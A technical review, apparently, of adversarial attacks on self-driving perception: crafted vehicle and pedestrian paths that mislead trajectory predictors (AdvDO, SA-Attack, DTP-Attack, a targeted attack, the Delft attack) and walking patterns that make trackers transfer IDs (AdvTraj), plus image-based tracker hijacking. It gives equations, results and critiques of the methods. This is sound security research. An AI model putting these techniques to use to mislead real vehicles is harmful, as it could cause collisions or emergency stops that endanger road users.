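The attack then starts from these controls and changes them to mislead the predictor. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so the software can compute how a little more throttle or steering at any moment would change the forecast. Projected gradient descent takes 30 steps to reduce

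$$\mathcal{L} = -E(\hat Y, Y) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{col}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{bh}} + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{dyn}},$$

while keeping the controls within fixed bounds. $E$ is the ADE of the forecast $\hat Y$, measured against the recorded future $Y$. The term $\ell_{\text{col}}$ penalises coming close to other road users, $\ell_{\text{bh}}$ penalises leaving the original path, and $\ell_{\text{dyn}}$ is the same penalty as before. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each penalty matters.

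The penalty for leaving the original path has a nominal tolerance of 1 m but no firm limit. By the published formula, the penalty is 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m, and it is multiplied by a weight $\beta$ of only 0.1. About 8 cm of extra forecast error therefore offsets the penalty for straying by 1 m.

To mislead several forecasts in a row, AdvDO adds up their losses.

### What AdvDO did to the forecasts

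Cao and colleagues tested two predictors on 150 nuScenes scenes, using two seconds of history to forecast the next six. One version of the attack fixes the car's state at the start of the history and lets it end up elsewhere. Another fixes the state at the end, so the car has its original position, heading and speed when the forecast begins. The table gives the ADE in metres, including results for the position-shifting attack of Zhang and colleagues.

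| Predictor | No attack | Shifted positions | Shifted positions, corrected limits | AdvDO, fixed end | AdvDO, fixed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

Between 9% and 14% of the paths from the position-shifting attack required tighter turns than a car can make. Limits on acceleration do not prevent this at low speed. Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature ($v^2\kappa$), so a car moving at 2 m/s with only 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration turns in a circle of 2 m radius. Cao and colleagues replaced the statistical limits with real vehicle limits, including one on curvature, and the position-shifting attack then had almost no effect.

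Realistic limits do not necessarily protect the predictors, because AdvDO kept within the curvature limit and did far more damage. On several measures of similarity, its paths were also closer to the recorded ones than those of the uncorrected position-shifting attack, so straying further does not explain the damage. More likely, the older attack does less damage under tight limits because it scales down the whole change to satisfy them, which leaves little of it.

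The version with a fixed end is the fairer test of whether a crafted past path misleads the predictor, because the car can still follow its recorded future. It raised the ADE by 0.43 m on average, compared with 1.49 m for the version with a fixed start. More than two thirds of the larger increase therefore depended on changing the car's position, heading or speed at the time of the forecast.

To check whether the paths looked normal, Cao and colleagues showed 50 of them on a map to five people with driving licences. On average, they judged that 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules. This result covers only traffic rules, and a lawful path can still look odd to a nearby driver.

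### Effects on a third road user and on the victim's plan

Many predictors model how road users influence each other, so one car's path can change the forecast for another. In an example from the AdvDO paper, the attacker's path changes the forecast for a third vehicle from a right turn to a left turn.

On average, the attack has little effect on forecasts for other road users. In the published version of the paper, Cao and colleagues report an average displacement error (ADE) under attack of 8.12 m for the attacker's own forecast and 2.03 m for everyone else's with AgentFormer, and 8.75 m and 1.98 m with Trajectron++. They describe these numbers as changes in the forecasts, but they appear to be total errors, because the off-road rates reported with them for other road users, 5.1% and 8.7%, are close to the rates without an attack. Compared with the normal errors of the model versions that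 use a map, the attack added only about 0.1 to 0.2 m to the average error for others, though a small average increase can include a few serious cases.

The paper also suggests that AgentFormer is more vulnerable because it models time and interaction together, but the attacker's forecast was slightly worse with Trajectron++.

Cao and colleagues also fed the attacked forecasts into two planners. One is rule-based and keeps to the middle of the lane. The other uses model predictive control (MPC), which optimises the car's controls over the next few seconds, and can leave the lane to avoid an obstacle. When the victim car followed a single six-second plan, it collided in 26 of 150 scenes using the rule-based planner. Using the MPC planner, it collided in 10 scenes and left the road in 43.

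The planners did much better when they could replan every half second, even though the attack then targeted six successive forecasts. Collisions fell to 12 and 7, and the MPC planner left the road in 23 scenes.

The experiment's crash count is probably too high, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In one case, the victim stopped because of a false forecast and another vehicle hit it from behind, though a real driver might have braked. The results also don't include collision counts for the same planners without an attack, so it is unclear how many of these crashes the attack caused.

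### Making the path rejoin normal driving

Small changes in the controls add up. An extra 0.5 m/s² of acceleration for two seconds puts a car 1 m ahead of its recorded position and makes it 1 m/s faster. Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *SA-Attack* that AdvDO's paths gradually drift away from the recorded path and no longer connect naturally with the part recorded afterwards.

Their attack first looks for a misleading shape, even if no car could drive it. It tries 20 random starting points and moves each position by at most 1 m. It then adds the car's true state at the beginning and the first true position of the future path at the end. A simulated car follows the resulting line, and the path it drives replaces the original history.

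The simulated car steers by pure pursuit, a method that aims at a point further along the line. The distance to that point is $p = 2v$, or two seconds of travel at the scene's average speed. If the point lies a distance $s$ to the side of the car's heading, the car aims for a curvature of

$$\kappa = \frac{2s}{p^2}.$$

The method is called speed-adaptive because the same misleading shape produces gentle steering at high speed and sharper steering at low speed. For example, a point half a metre to the side requires a curve of 400 m radius at 10 m/s, but one of 16 m at 2 m/s. The curvature changes linearly within each 0.2 m of travel, and a limit on how fast it may change prevents sudden movements of the steering wheel.

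On nuScenes and Apolloscape, the attack raised the average displacement error (ADE) of the predictors GRIP++ and Trajectron++ by an average of 120% using only gentle driving. None of its paths needed more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration, while about 10% of those from Zhang and colleagues' attack needed more than 6 m/s².

Part of the increase may come simply from how SA-Attack sets the car's speed. It moves the car along the whole path at the scene's average speed and takes positions at equal intervals. A car that was braking in the recording then travels at a steady speed, and a forecast based on that speed will place the car too far ahead even if the shape of the path causes no error.

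Schumann and colleagues, at TU Delft in the Netherlands, let the future path change as well. Their attack alters acceleration and curvature both before and after the moment of the forecast. Acceleration may differ from the recorded value by up to 2 m/s² and curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. To keep the car near the recorded path, they add the penalty

$$\ell = -\ln(d_{\max} - d), \qquad d_{\max} = 0.9\text{ m},$$

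where $d$ is the distance from that path. The penalty becomes infinite as $d$ approaches 0.9 m, so the car cannot cross this limit, unlike the 1 m tolerance in AdvDO. In the future part only sideways distance counts, so the car may arrive a little early or late as long as it completes the same turn.

Requiring such a future removed most of the effect. In tests on simulated left turns, the attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 0.12 m to about 1 m when it changed only the past controls, but to only 0.25 m when the car had to be able to complete its turn. The largest shift in the car's past positions fell from 0.84 m to 0.15 m. More of the effect remained when the attack targeted the forecast's endpoint instead of its average error, with an ADE of 0.58 m.

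These errors look tiny compared with those of AdvDO and SA-Attack, but the forecasts covered only 1.2 seconds. If a predictor gets a car's sideways speed wrong by 0.3 m/s, its forecast is 0.36 m off after 1.2 seconds and 1.8 m off after six. The Delft result is therefore better evidence of how much of an attack's effect comes from a changed manoeuvre than of how large the remaining error would be in a longer forecast.

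The limits also suit slow turns better than fast roads. The equations leave out tyre grip, and at 20 m/s an extra curvature of 0.05 per metre would add 20 m/s² of sideways acceleration. On a motorway, the method would also need a limit on sideways acceleration, $v^2\kappa$.

Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack that hides a coming collision. The attacker's future path leads into the victim, while the forecast stays close to what it would have been without an attack. With realistic controls, the path led to a collision in 72% of cases. The forecasts were still about as accurate as usual when compared with the recorded turn, and the past positions had moved by at most 7 cm on average. The attacker hardly needed to mislead the predictor, because it could steer into the victim during the 1.2 seconds after the forecast. This is a real danger, but weak evidence of a flaw in how the predictor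 interprets past motion.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* uses the Delft method, which it calls the only available attack that is realistic and preserves the vehicle's original behaviour. SA-Attack and Adv-GAN have the same aim but use different methods. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Adv-GAN as a neural network that proposes changes to a path, followed by model predictive control to make them realistic and safe.

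### Steering the forecast to a chosen path

An attack that only maximises error may push the forecast to the harmless side of the road. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, let the attacker choose the false forecast instead. In their example, a car wants the victim to expect it to speed up and move into the gap in front of the victim. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ to the past positions that minimises

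$$J(\delta) = \sum_{m=1}^{L} w_m\,\lVert \hat p_m(\delta) - q_m \rVert,$$

where $\hat p_m$ are the forecast positions, $q_m$ the positions the attacker wants the victim to expect, and $w_m$ weights that add up to one. Later positions have larger weights, because where the car seems to be going often matters more than how it gets there.

On Apolloscape, the target paths for GRIP++ were on average 2.36 m from the true ones, and the attack brought the forecasts to within 0.14 m of the targets. For Trajectron++, the figures were 2.70 m and 0.28 m. Small random shifts in the positions left the forecasts more than 2 m from the targets, so ordinary noise would not produce the same result. When Tan and colleagues added similar noise to the crafted paths, the forecasts stayed within about half a metre of the targets, so an attacker would not have to follow a crafted path perfectly.

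These distances call for some caution because Tan and colleagues report a normal error of 1.3 cm for GRIP++ on Apolloscape, while Zhang and colleagues measured an ADE of 1.97 m. The two figures cannot describe the same quantity, although both papers define their measure as an average distance.

When the chosen forecast required a much higher speed than the car's past motion suggested, the attack could not produce it without looser physical limits. Tan and colleagues took their physical limits from Zhang and colleagues and left paths based on a vehicle model for future work. Their results show how precisely an attacker can control these predictors' output, but do not show that a car could drive the paths required.

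### An attack that needs only a yes or no

DTP-Attack, by Li and colleagues, moves a misleading path back towards the recorded one without setting physical limits. It alternates between sideways steps, which change the path's shape while keeping it about as far from the recorded path, and forward steps, which move it closer. If the forecast is no longer wrong enough after a step, the attack tries a smaller one, reducing sideways steps by 5% and forward steps by 10%. The search ends when no useful forward step remains.

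The search stops once an attack just meets its target, so its results are little guide to the largest error an attacker could cause. Attacks meant to fake a move to the left shifted the forecast by 2.01 to 2.33 m on average, just over the required 2 m. For Trajectron++ with a map, the target for the attack on average displacement error (ADE) was above 7.5 m, but the mean result was only 4.05 m, so the attack must often have failed.

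The table compares the five approaches.

| Attack | What it changes | How it keeps the path drivable | Knowledge of the predictor | Recordings | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDO, Cao and colleagues | Past acceleration and curvature | Vehicle model, bounded controls, penalties | Full | nuScenes | ADE up by 70–85% |
| SA-Attack, Yin and colleagues | Past positions, then redrawn by a simulated car | Limit on how fast curvature changes | Full | nuScenes, Apolloscape | ADE up by 120% on average |
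| Targeted attack, Tan and colleagues | Past positions | 1 m limit and statistical limits on motion | Full | nuScenes, Apolloscape | Forecasts 0.03–0.28 m from the chosen path on average |
| Delft attack, Schumann and colleagues | Past and future acceleration and curvature | Vehicle model, bounded controls, firm 0.9 m limit | Full | Simulated left turns | ADE from 0.12 to 0.25 m |
| DTP-Attack, Li and colleagues | Past positions | Closeness to the recorded path during the search, a vehicle check afterwards | Yes-or-no answers | nuScenes, Apolloscape | False manoeuvre in 41–81% of cases |

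The results do not form a ranking. The forecasts cover between 1.2 and six seconds, and the attacks have different goals.

### Is staying close enough?

Li and colleagues argue that explicit physical limits are unnecessary because a path close to a real one will be drivable anyway. They also object that fixed limits cannot suit both motorways and city streets. This second objection is somewhat persuasive against limits taken from a dataset's statistics, but less so against a vehicle model, which can adapt to speed, as in SA-Attack.

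The main claim is partly true, because a forward step shrinks every shift in the same proportion, along with any extra acceleration the shifts require. But the search stops when shrinking the shifts further would make the forecast error too small, even if a car still couldn't drive the path.

How much closeness guarantees depends on the time between positions. If no position moves by more than $d$, the required acceleration can still change by as much as

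$$\frac{4d}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Shifting each position by up to 30 cm can change the path's acceleration by as much as 4.8 m/s² when positions are half a second apart, and by as much as 120 m/s² when they are a tenth of a second apart. The change is largest when neighbouring positions shift in opposite directions, which is also how an attacker causes the largest error in a simple constant-velocity forecaster.

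The Delft tests show that this happens in practice. When Schumann and colleagues let their attack shift positions without a vehicle model, the paths were only 12 to 20 cm from the recorded ones on average, but driving them would have taken an average acceleration of 36 to 56 m/s². This rules out closeness as a general substitute for physical limits. It does not directly refute DTP-Attack, because the Delft attack was not set up to minimise the distance from the recorded path, and its positions were a tenth of a second apart, while Li and colleagues tested DTP-Attack on positions half a second apart.

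Even at half-second intervals, the crafted paths may be further from the originals than they seem. Li and colleagues report changes of 0.12 to 0.45 m, but calculate them as mean squared errors. If these figures are squared distances, the typical shift is their square root, 0.35 to 0.67 m.

Li and colleagues' own scoring of faked manoeuvres also relies on a physical check, which uses the vehicle model from SA-Attack. Between 19% and 59% of attempts failed, depending on the predictor and the recordings, but they do not report how many of these misled the predictor and failed only the physical check. If almost none did, their claim would hold for recordings of this kind.

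## How can a path make a tracker confuse two road users?

A crafted path can make the tracker attach one pedestrian's latest position to another pedestrian's track. This corrupts the history that the tracker supplies to the predictor, which can forecast the wrong future even from an accurate history.

Wang and colleagues first presented AdvTraj at a security conference in December 2024. It computes paths that make a tracker confuse two road users even though the detector still places every bounding box correctly.

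### What an ID transfer does

Suppose a tracker has given the attacker label 1 and a nearby pedestrian label 2. This pedestrian, the target, walks normally and takes no part in the attack. In an ID transfer, the tracker gives label 1 to the target and a different label, usually 2, to the attacker.

An ID switch is a simpler tracking error in which a road user receives a different label. If the label is new, the predictor starts again with an empty history. After a transfer, the target has a full history, but most of it belongs to another road user.

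This matters even if the two people are close together. Suppose both walk parallel to the road, with the target half a metre nearer to it. After the transfer, the history under label 1 shows one person moving half a metre towards the road from one position to the next. A constant-velocity forecaster that receives a position every half second would calculate a sideways speed of 1 m/s and predict that the target will be 3 m closer to the road three seconds later.

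### The wrong pairing has to be cheaper

Let $a$ and $b$ be the boxes that the detector finds for the attacker and the target, and $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ the boxes that the Kalman filter predicts for their tracks. The cost $d$ of matching two boxes is $1-\text{IoU}$. Since the tracker chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost, it exchanges the two labels if

$$d(a,\hat b) + d(b,\hat a) < d(a,\hat a) + d(b,\hat b).$$

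Wang and colleagues call this condition C1. Its left side is the cost of the swapped pairing, and its right side is the cost of the correct one. Two further conditions require the target to fit the attacker's track, and the attacker to fit the target's track, better than any third road user. According to the paper, these conditions guarantee that nobody else receives either label. This claim is slightly too strong, because the tracker minimises the total cost over all road users, so a third road user who fits their own track badly could still receive one of the two labels. Wang and colleagues assume that everyone else moves predictably and concentrate on C1.

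Getting close to the target is not enough to make the tracker confuse the two people. Suppose both move along a line and have boxes of length 1, with the attacker walking steadily at position 9.7 and the target at 10.0. The filter predicts both positions correctly, so the correct pairing has a cost of 0. The swapped pairing has a cost of 0.92, even though the boxes overlap by more than two thirds of their length. If the attacker walked steadily even closer to the target, the correct pairing would still have a cost of 0.

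The attacker therefore also has to make the filter mispredict the attacker's own position. Suppose it slows down abruptly, so that it is at 9.7 when the filter expects it at 10.1. If the centres of two boxes are a distance $s$ apart, the boxes share a length of $1-s$ and together cover $1+s$, which gives a cost of

$$d = 1-\frac{1-s}{1+s} = \frac{2s}{1+s} \qquad \text{for } s \le 1.$$

The table gives the costs for two predictions of the target's position, with totals calculated before rounding.

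| Match | Target predicted at 10.0 | Target predicted at 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with its own track | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Target with its own track | 0 | 0.182 |
| **Correct pairing, total** | **0.571** | **0.753** |
| Attacker with the target's track | 0.462 | 0.333 |
| Target with the attacker's track | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| **Swapped pairing, total** | **0.643** | **0.515** |

The tracker keeps the two labels where they are when the filter predicts the target's position exactly, even though its prediction for the attacker is off by 40% of a box length. If the filter also places the target a tenth of a box length too far back, the swapped pairing becomes the better match and the tracker switches the labels.

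### Why the target's own prediction has to be off

Wang and colleagues do not discuss this dependence on the target's prediction, but it follows from C1 and a known property of IoU. IoU is the same as the Jaccard index, which measures how similar two sets are (Bădică and Bădică, 2026, *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*). One minus this index is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two sets is never greater than the total distance via a third. Kosub (2016) proves this in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* for any measure of a set's size, including the lengths and areas of boxes.

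Going from the attacker's box to its predicted box by way of the target's two boxes gives

$$d(a,\hat a) \le d(a,\hat b) + d(\hat b,b) + d(b,\hat a).$$

Adding $d(b,\hat b)$ to both sides turns the left side into the cost of the correct pairing:

$$d(a,\hat a) + d(b,\hat b) \le d(a,\hat b) + d(b,\hat a) + 2\,d(b,\hat b).$$

The correct pairing's total matching cost can therefore exceed the swapped pairing's by at most twice the target's own matching cost. If the filter predicts the target's position exactly, that cost is zero, and the attacker can at best produce a tie. With the target predicted at 9.9, the limit is 0.364 and the actual difference is 0.238. By the same reasoning, the filter must also mispredict the attacker's position for the swapped pairing to have the lower cost. The attacker can cause that error by changing speed, but it has no direct control over the error in the target's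 prediction.

A very small error can be enough to swap the labels. In the example, they swap when the filter places the target about 2.3% of a box length too far back, which is little more than one pixel for a pedestrian whose box is 50 pixels wide. *Observation-Centric SORT* reports that objects in MOT17, a standard collection of pedestrian videos, move sideways by about two pixels per frame on average, and that the noise in a filter's velocity estimate can be as large as the velocity itself. Errors of the required size should therefore be common, but they must also be in the right direction. If the filter predicts the target at 10.1 instead of 9.9, the two pairings tie at a cost of 0.753.

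When the target is occluded, a tracker can confuse the two road users even if it predicts the target's position perfectly. Suppose the attacker hides the target from the camera, so that the detector returns only the attacker's box at 9.7. The matching cost for this box is 0.571 with the attacker's track at 10.1 and 0.462 with the target's track at 10.0, so the tracker gives the target's label to the attacker. The triangle argument also does not directly cover trackers that add appearance or other information to the matching cost.

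### Choosing each step

An attacker has no gradient to follow through the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the lowest total cost, because small movements usually leave the pairing unchanged until one suddenly switches it. AdvTraj instead works on the costs in C1, which change gradually as the boxes move.

These costs compare boxes in the camera image, but the attacker has to decide where to go on the ground. If the attack optimised the image box directly, it might choose one that corresponds to a person floating in the air. Wang and colleagues therefore optimise a step $\delta = (\Delta x, \Delta y)$ on the ground and calculate the image box that results. They describe the attacker as a three-dimensional box and project each of its eight corners $(x, y, z)$ into the image:

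$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \\ z' \end{bmatrix} = P \begin{bmatrix} x+\Delta x \\ y+\Delta y \\ z \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (u, v) = \left(\frac{x'}{z'}, \frac{y'}{z'}\right).$$

The matrix $P$ describes the camera's position, direction and lens. Dividing by the depth $z'$ makes distant objects appear smaller. An accurate detector would return the smallest upright rectangle around the eight projected corners.

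The projection makes some steps far more useful than others. Suppose a pedestrian half a metre wide appears 50 pixels wide at a distance of 10 m. If this person steps 35 cm sideways, the box shifts by 35 pixels, or 70% of its width. A step of the same length directly away from the camera shrinks the box by only about 3%. If the camera is on a moving car, $P$ changes with every frame, and so does the effect of a given step.

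For each frame $t$, the attack looks for the step that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = d\big(a_t(\delta),\,\hat b_t\big) + d\big(\hat b_{t+1},\,\hat a_{t+1}(\delta)\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The first term is small if the attacker's box is close to where the filter predicts the target to be now. The second is small if, after the filter processes this step, its predictions for the attacker and the target in the next frame are close together. The attacker's earlier movements have already determined the filter's current prediction for the attacker, so a step can only influence the next prediction. The second term uses the target's predicted position because its real position in the next frame isn't known yet.

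The ordinary IoU cost is 1 whenever two boxes don't overlap, however far apart they are, so it can't guide the search. The attack therefore adds a term equal to the squared distance between the box centres divided by the squared diagonal of the smallest box around both. In one dimension, two boxes of length 1 have a cost of 1.56 when their centres are 3 apart and 1.44 when they are 2 apart, so the search can use the change in cost to choose a direction. Wang and colleagues use this version only to compute the path. They score the results by running each tracker with its original cost and default settings.

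AdvTraj improves the step with five rounds of gradient descent, shortens it if it exceeds $\varepsilon$, and repeats this for each new frame. The attacks on predictors search over a complete history. Planning one step at a time, as AdvTraj does, saves computation and lets the attacker respond to the target's movements.

In the pedestrian simulations, $\varepsilon$ was 35 cm per frame at ten frames a second, so the top speed was 3.5 m/s. The formula limits speed but not acceleration. It allows a walker to stop from 3.5 m/s within one frame, which requires a deceleration of 35 m/s² that no person can achieve. Reversing direction at full speed would take twice that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that drastic changes of direction may be hard to perform in reality. Their computed paths have weaker physical limits than the vehicle paths of Cao and colleagues, who bounded both acceleration and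 curvature.

### Where the linear-motion assumption fails

To see what the computed paths had in common, Wang and colleagues let the target move in a straight line at constant speed and started the attacker from random positions. In one recurring pattern, the attacker comes from behind and slows down sharply near the target, so the filter predicts the attacker's position too far ahead. In the other, the attacker starts ahead of the target and speeds up in the target's direction as the target passes, so the filter predicts the attacker's position too far back.

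Both patterns exploit the assumption of constant velocity. At ten frames a second, a person who stops abruptly from 3 m/s is 30 cm behind the predicted position in the next frame, more than half the width of a pedestrian's box. If someone else is near the predicted position, the track fits that person better than the one who stopped. In the worked example above, which shows the slowing pattern, the filter places the attacker 0.4 box lengths too far ahead.

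Many trackers share this assumption, so a path computed to confuse one may work on others. Such a path may also occur without an attacker, for instance when a jogger catches up with a friend and slows to a walk.

### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested AdvTraj in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 100 randomised runs in each of three pedestrian scenes. In the surveillance scene, a fixed camera looked down on a walking area. The two driving scenes used a car's camera. In one, pedestrians crossed in front of the stationary car. In the other, the car drove at 20 km/h alongside people walking parallel to the road.

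The researchers designed the attack with full knowledge of SORT, then tried the same paths against five other trackers. ByteTrack and OC-SORT (introduced in *Observation-Centric SORT*) rely on motion and box overlap, as SORT does. Deep OC-SORT, BoT-SORT and StrongSORT also compare appearance. The attacker and the target looked identical throughout. An attack succeeded if the tracker swapped their labels and the labels stayed swapped. The baseline was how often a tracker confused two pedestrians who crossed paths at random.

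| Tracker | Crossing ahead, attack / baseline | Walking alongside, attack / baseline | Surveillance, attack / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT, full knowledge | 100% / 15% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 0% |
| ByteTrack | 45% / 16% | 66% / 5% | 89% / 0% |
| OC-SORT | 69% / 15% | 69% / 3% | 92% / 0% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 74% / 15% | 80% / 4% | 93% / 0% |
| BoT-SORT | 78% / 12% | 79% / 10% | 74% / 0% |
| StrongSORT | 77% / 6% | 85% / 2% | 84% / 0% |

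The 100% success rate against SORT means that every attack succeeded eventually. An attack continues frame by frame until the labels swap, for up to 150 frames (15 seconds). In further tests with target speeds between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s, the success rate against SORT stayed close to 100%, dipping slightly for the fastest targets in the crossing scene because some attackers started too far away to catch up in time. The success rate against the other trackers fell mildly as the target walked faster.

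Transferred paths worked at least 29 percentage points more often than the baseline in every scene, which is strong evidence that the trackers share a weakness. It is less clear how much of this gap comes from the optimisation, because an attacker stays near the target, while two people on random crossing paths may be close only briefly. A better baseline would be a walker who stays beside the target for equally long but moves at a steady speed.

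Wang and colleagues conclude that the two motion-only trackers resist transferred attacks better than the three that use appearance, but their results support this only in the driving scenes. There, the average success rate was 62% against the motion-only trackers and 79% against the others. In the surveillance scene, the rate was higher against the motion-only trackers, at 91% compared with 84%.

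The two people in this case also look the same, which is unusual. When they overlap, comparing their appearance may even mislead the tracker, because the image inside one person's box then contains part of the other. The researchers replayed the computed paths with 25 combinations of outfits, and the paths still worked when the two people looked different, though the simulator offered only a limited choice of pedestrians.

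The simulator also supplied exact bounding boxes, even for people partly hidden behind someone else. This isolates the association step, so the experiment tests whether a path alone can confuse it. But a real detector may shift, merge or lose boxes when two people overlap in the image, as they must for this attack to work.

### Results with real people

In the real-world tests, a member of the research team played the attacker, imitating one of the two patterns by eye without a computed path or access to the tracker's output, while another walked straight ahead. The researchers filmed them from a rooftop and from a camera on the front of a Toyota Prius in an empty car park, then ran the footage through a detector, YOLOv5, and the six trackers. They made 40 attempts per condition.

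The rule for success was looser than in the simulation. A transfer in either direction counted as a success, even if only one of the two original labels remained, because trackers can lose a hidden person's track naturally. The table gives the attack's success rate, with the baseline in brackets, for similar clothes (both people in black) and different clothes (one in black, one in white).

| Tracker | Surveillance, similar | Surveillance, different | Crossing, similar | Crossing, different | Alongside, similar | Alongside, different |
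|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) | 37.5% (16%) | 37.5% (16%) | 30% (15%) | 25% (15%) |
| ByteTrack | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) | 37.5% (16%) | 32.5% (16%) | 20% (10%) | 20% (5%) |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) | 35% (10%) | 40% (12%) | 40% (5%) | 30% (5%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) | 30% (12%) | 32.5% (8%) | 45% (20%) | 20% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) | 37.5% (10%) | 17.5% (2%) | 20% (5%) | 0% (0%) |
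| StrongSORT | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 15% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

Success rates ranged from 0% to 45%, and most were at least twice the baseline. With 40 attempts, small differences mean little. A result of 45% is 18 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 60%. Some reported rates also don't match the number of runs the paper describes. BoT-SORT's 6.5% cannot come from 40 attempts, which only allow steps of 2.5 percentage points, and baselines of 5% and 15% cannot come from 50 recordings per clothing condition.

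As expected, clothing made almost no difference to the three motion-only trackers, which averaged 33% with similar clothes and 31% with different ones. For the three trackers that compare appearance, the average halved, from 22% to 11%. They also did better than the motion-only trackers in both conditions, which reverses the pattern from the simulated driving scenes.

Appearance helps a tracker resist the attack only if the tracker uses it well. DeepSORT, an older tracker that Wang and colleagues tested separately, matches mainly by appearance and uses motion only to rule out unlikely matches. The attack succeeded against DeepSORT in 50% to 75% of attempts, but the baseline was also high, at 22.5% to 40%.

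StrongSORT's zeros count only transfers of a label between the two people, not other label changes. In the surveillance tests, StrongSORT gave the attacker a different label in 60% of attempts, and BoT-SORT did so in 80%. These trackers rarely confused the two people, but they often lost track of the one who changed speed. In a self-driving car, that person's history would then restart just when their motion was hardest to predict.

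Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulated and real-world results to human imprecision and imperfect detections. The frame rate may also have contributed, since the simulated camera delivered ten frames a second and the real one thirty. If a filter corrects its velocity by the same share of each gap between predicted and detected position, its lag behind a steadily braking object grows with the square of the time between frames, so the lag would be one ninth as large at thirty frames a second as at ten. Occlusion can counteract this by leaving the filter without corrections for several frames. The attacker blocked the camera's view of the target in half the attempts and walked behind the target in the other half, but the published results do not separate the two cases.

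### Vehicles, and one test with a complete driving system

Most of the evidence concerns pedestrians. Wang and colleagues also tested two vehicles driving in the same direction in adjacent lanes, filmed from the roadside. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 83% of 100 runs against SORT and in 40% to 83% against the other trackers. In a car park with two BMW SUVs, one black and one white, the success rate ranged from zero against StrongSORT to about 67% against OC-SORT. These figures come from only 15 attempts, and they report no baseline for vehicles.

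From a roadside camera, one car can partly cover another in the next lane, so their image boxes can overlap even though the cars do not overlap on the ground. A tracker that compares boxes seen from above, as many lidar trackers do, would assign the maximum cost of 1 to both wrong matches as long as each predicted box stayed in its own lane, so the correct pairing could never have a higher cost. The vehicle results therefore apply to a particular camera view and provide little evidence about lidar-based tracking of neighbouring cars.

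None of the success rates for vehicles or pedestrians measure how a self-driving car would react. The real footage came from a camera and went through the trackers later, so no car was forecasting or braking at the time.

Wang and colleagues connected the Baidu Apollo driving system to the CARLA simulator and had it drive towards two pedestrians who were walking parallel to the road. When both walked at a steady 1 m/s, the car passed them without braking. In the attack, one pedestrian stopped abruptly and the tracker transferred that pedestrian's ID to the other. The combined history appeared to turn towards the road, so Apollo predicted that the second pedestrian would cross, and the car made an emergency stop. This shows that an ID transfer can affect a complete driving system, but a single case can't show how often that would happen.

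### Attacks that alter the image instead

Earlier attacks on trackers fed them false boxes. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that trackers tolerate missed detections. With commonly recommended settings and thirty frames a second, a tracker keeps a track for 60 frames after detections stop matching it. An attack that makes a car invisible to the detector therefore has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames before the track disappears. If it had a 98% chance of success in each frame, independently of the others, it would have only a 30% chance of succeeding in all 60.

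Jia and colleagues proposed placing a pattern on a car to hide its true bounding box and create a false one slightly to the side. The attack shifts the false box as far as it can while the tracker still matches it to the same car. The Kalman filter then infers a sideways velocity, and the predicted position drifts away from the car. When the true box returns, it may be too far from the track to match. The false track can persist for two seconds. The real car is missing from the tracker's output for 0.2 seconds, until the tracker has enough detections to start a new track.

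In tests on 20 clips of recorded driving, this attack succeeded nearly every time when it affected three consecutive frames, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. Like AdvTraj, it exploits the filter's trust in a recent velocity, but in AdvTraj the attacker actually moved at that velocity a moment earlier.

The near-perfect result depends on fooling the detector in exactly the intended way. Ma, Wang and colleagues point out in *ControlLoc* (2025) that the original evaluation specified the false boxes by hand instead of making a detector produce them. When they rebuilt the attack from its published description, it succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and in none with a real car. Their own version, which shows a computed pattern on a monitor, succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests and 79% of tests with a real vehicle. In simulations with Baidu Apollo, it caused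 collisions in 72.5% of the runs intended to cause them and needless emergency stops in 96.3% of the others. The evidence that image-based attacks can disrupt a complete driving system is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for AdvTraj, which comes from a single case.

AttrackZone, introduced in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022), projects light patterns into a scene to move a tracker's box around an object. Muller, Man and colleagues (2023) report in *Demo* that it worked 92% of the time and needed 0.3 to 3 seconds of projection. It targets Siamese trackers, neural networks that follow a single object by searching each new image for something that resembles it. Ma and colleagues argue that the method does not carry over to the multi-object trackers self-driving cars need, partly because those trackers require an object's new box to overlap with its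 previous one.

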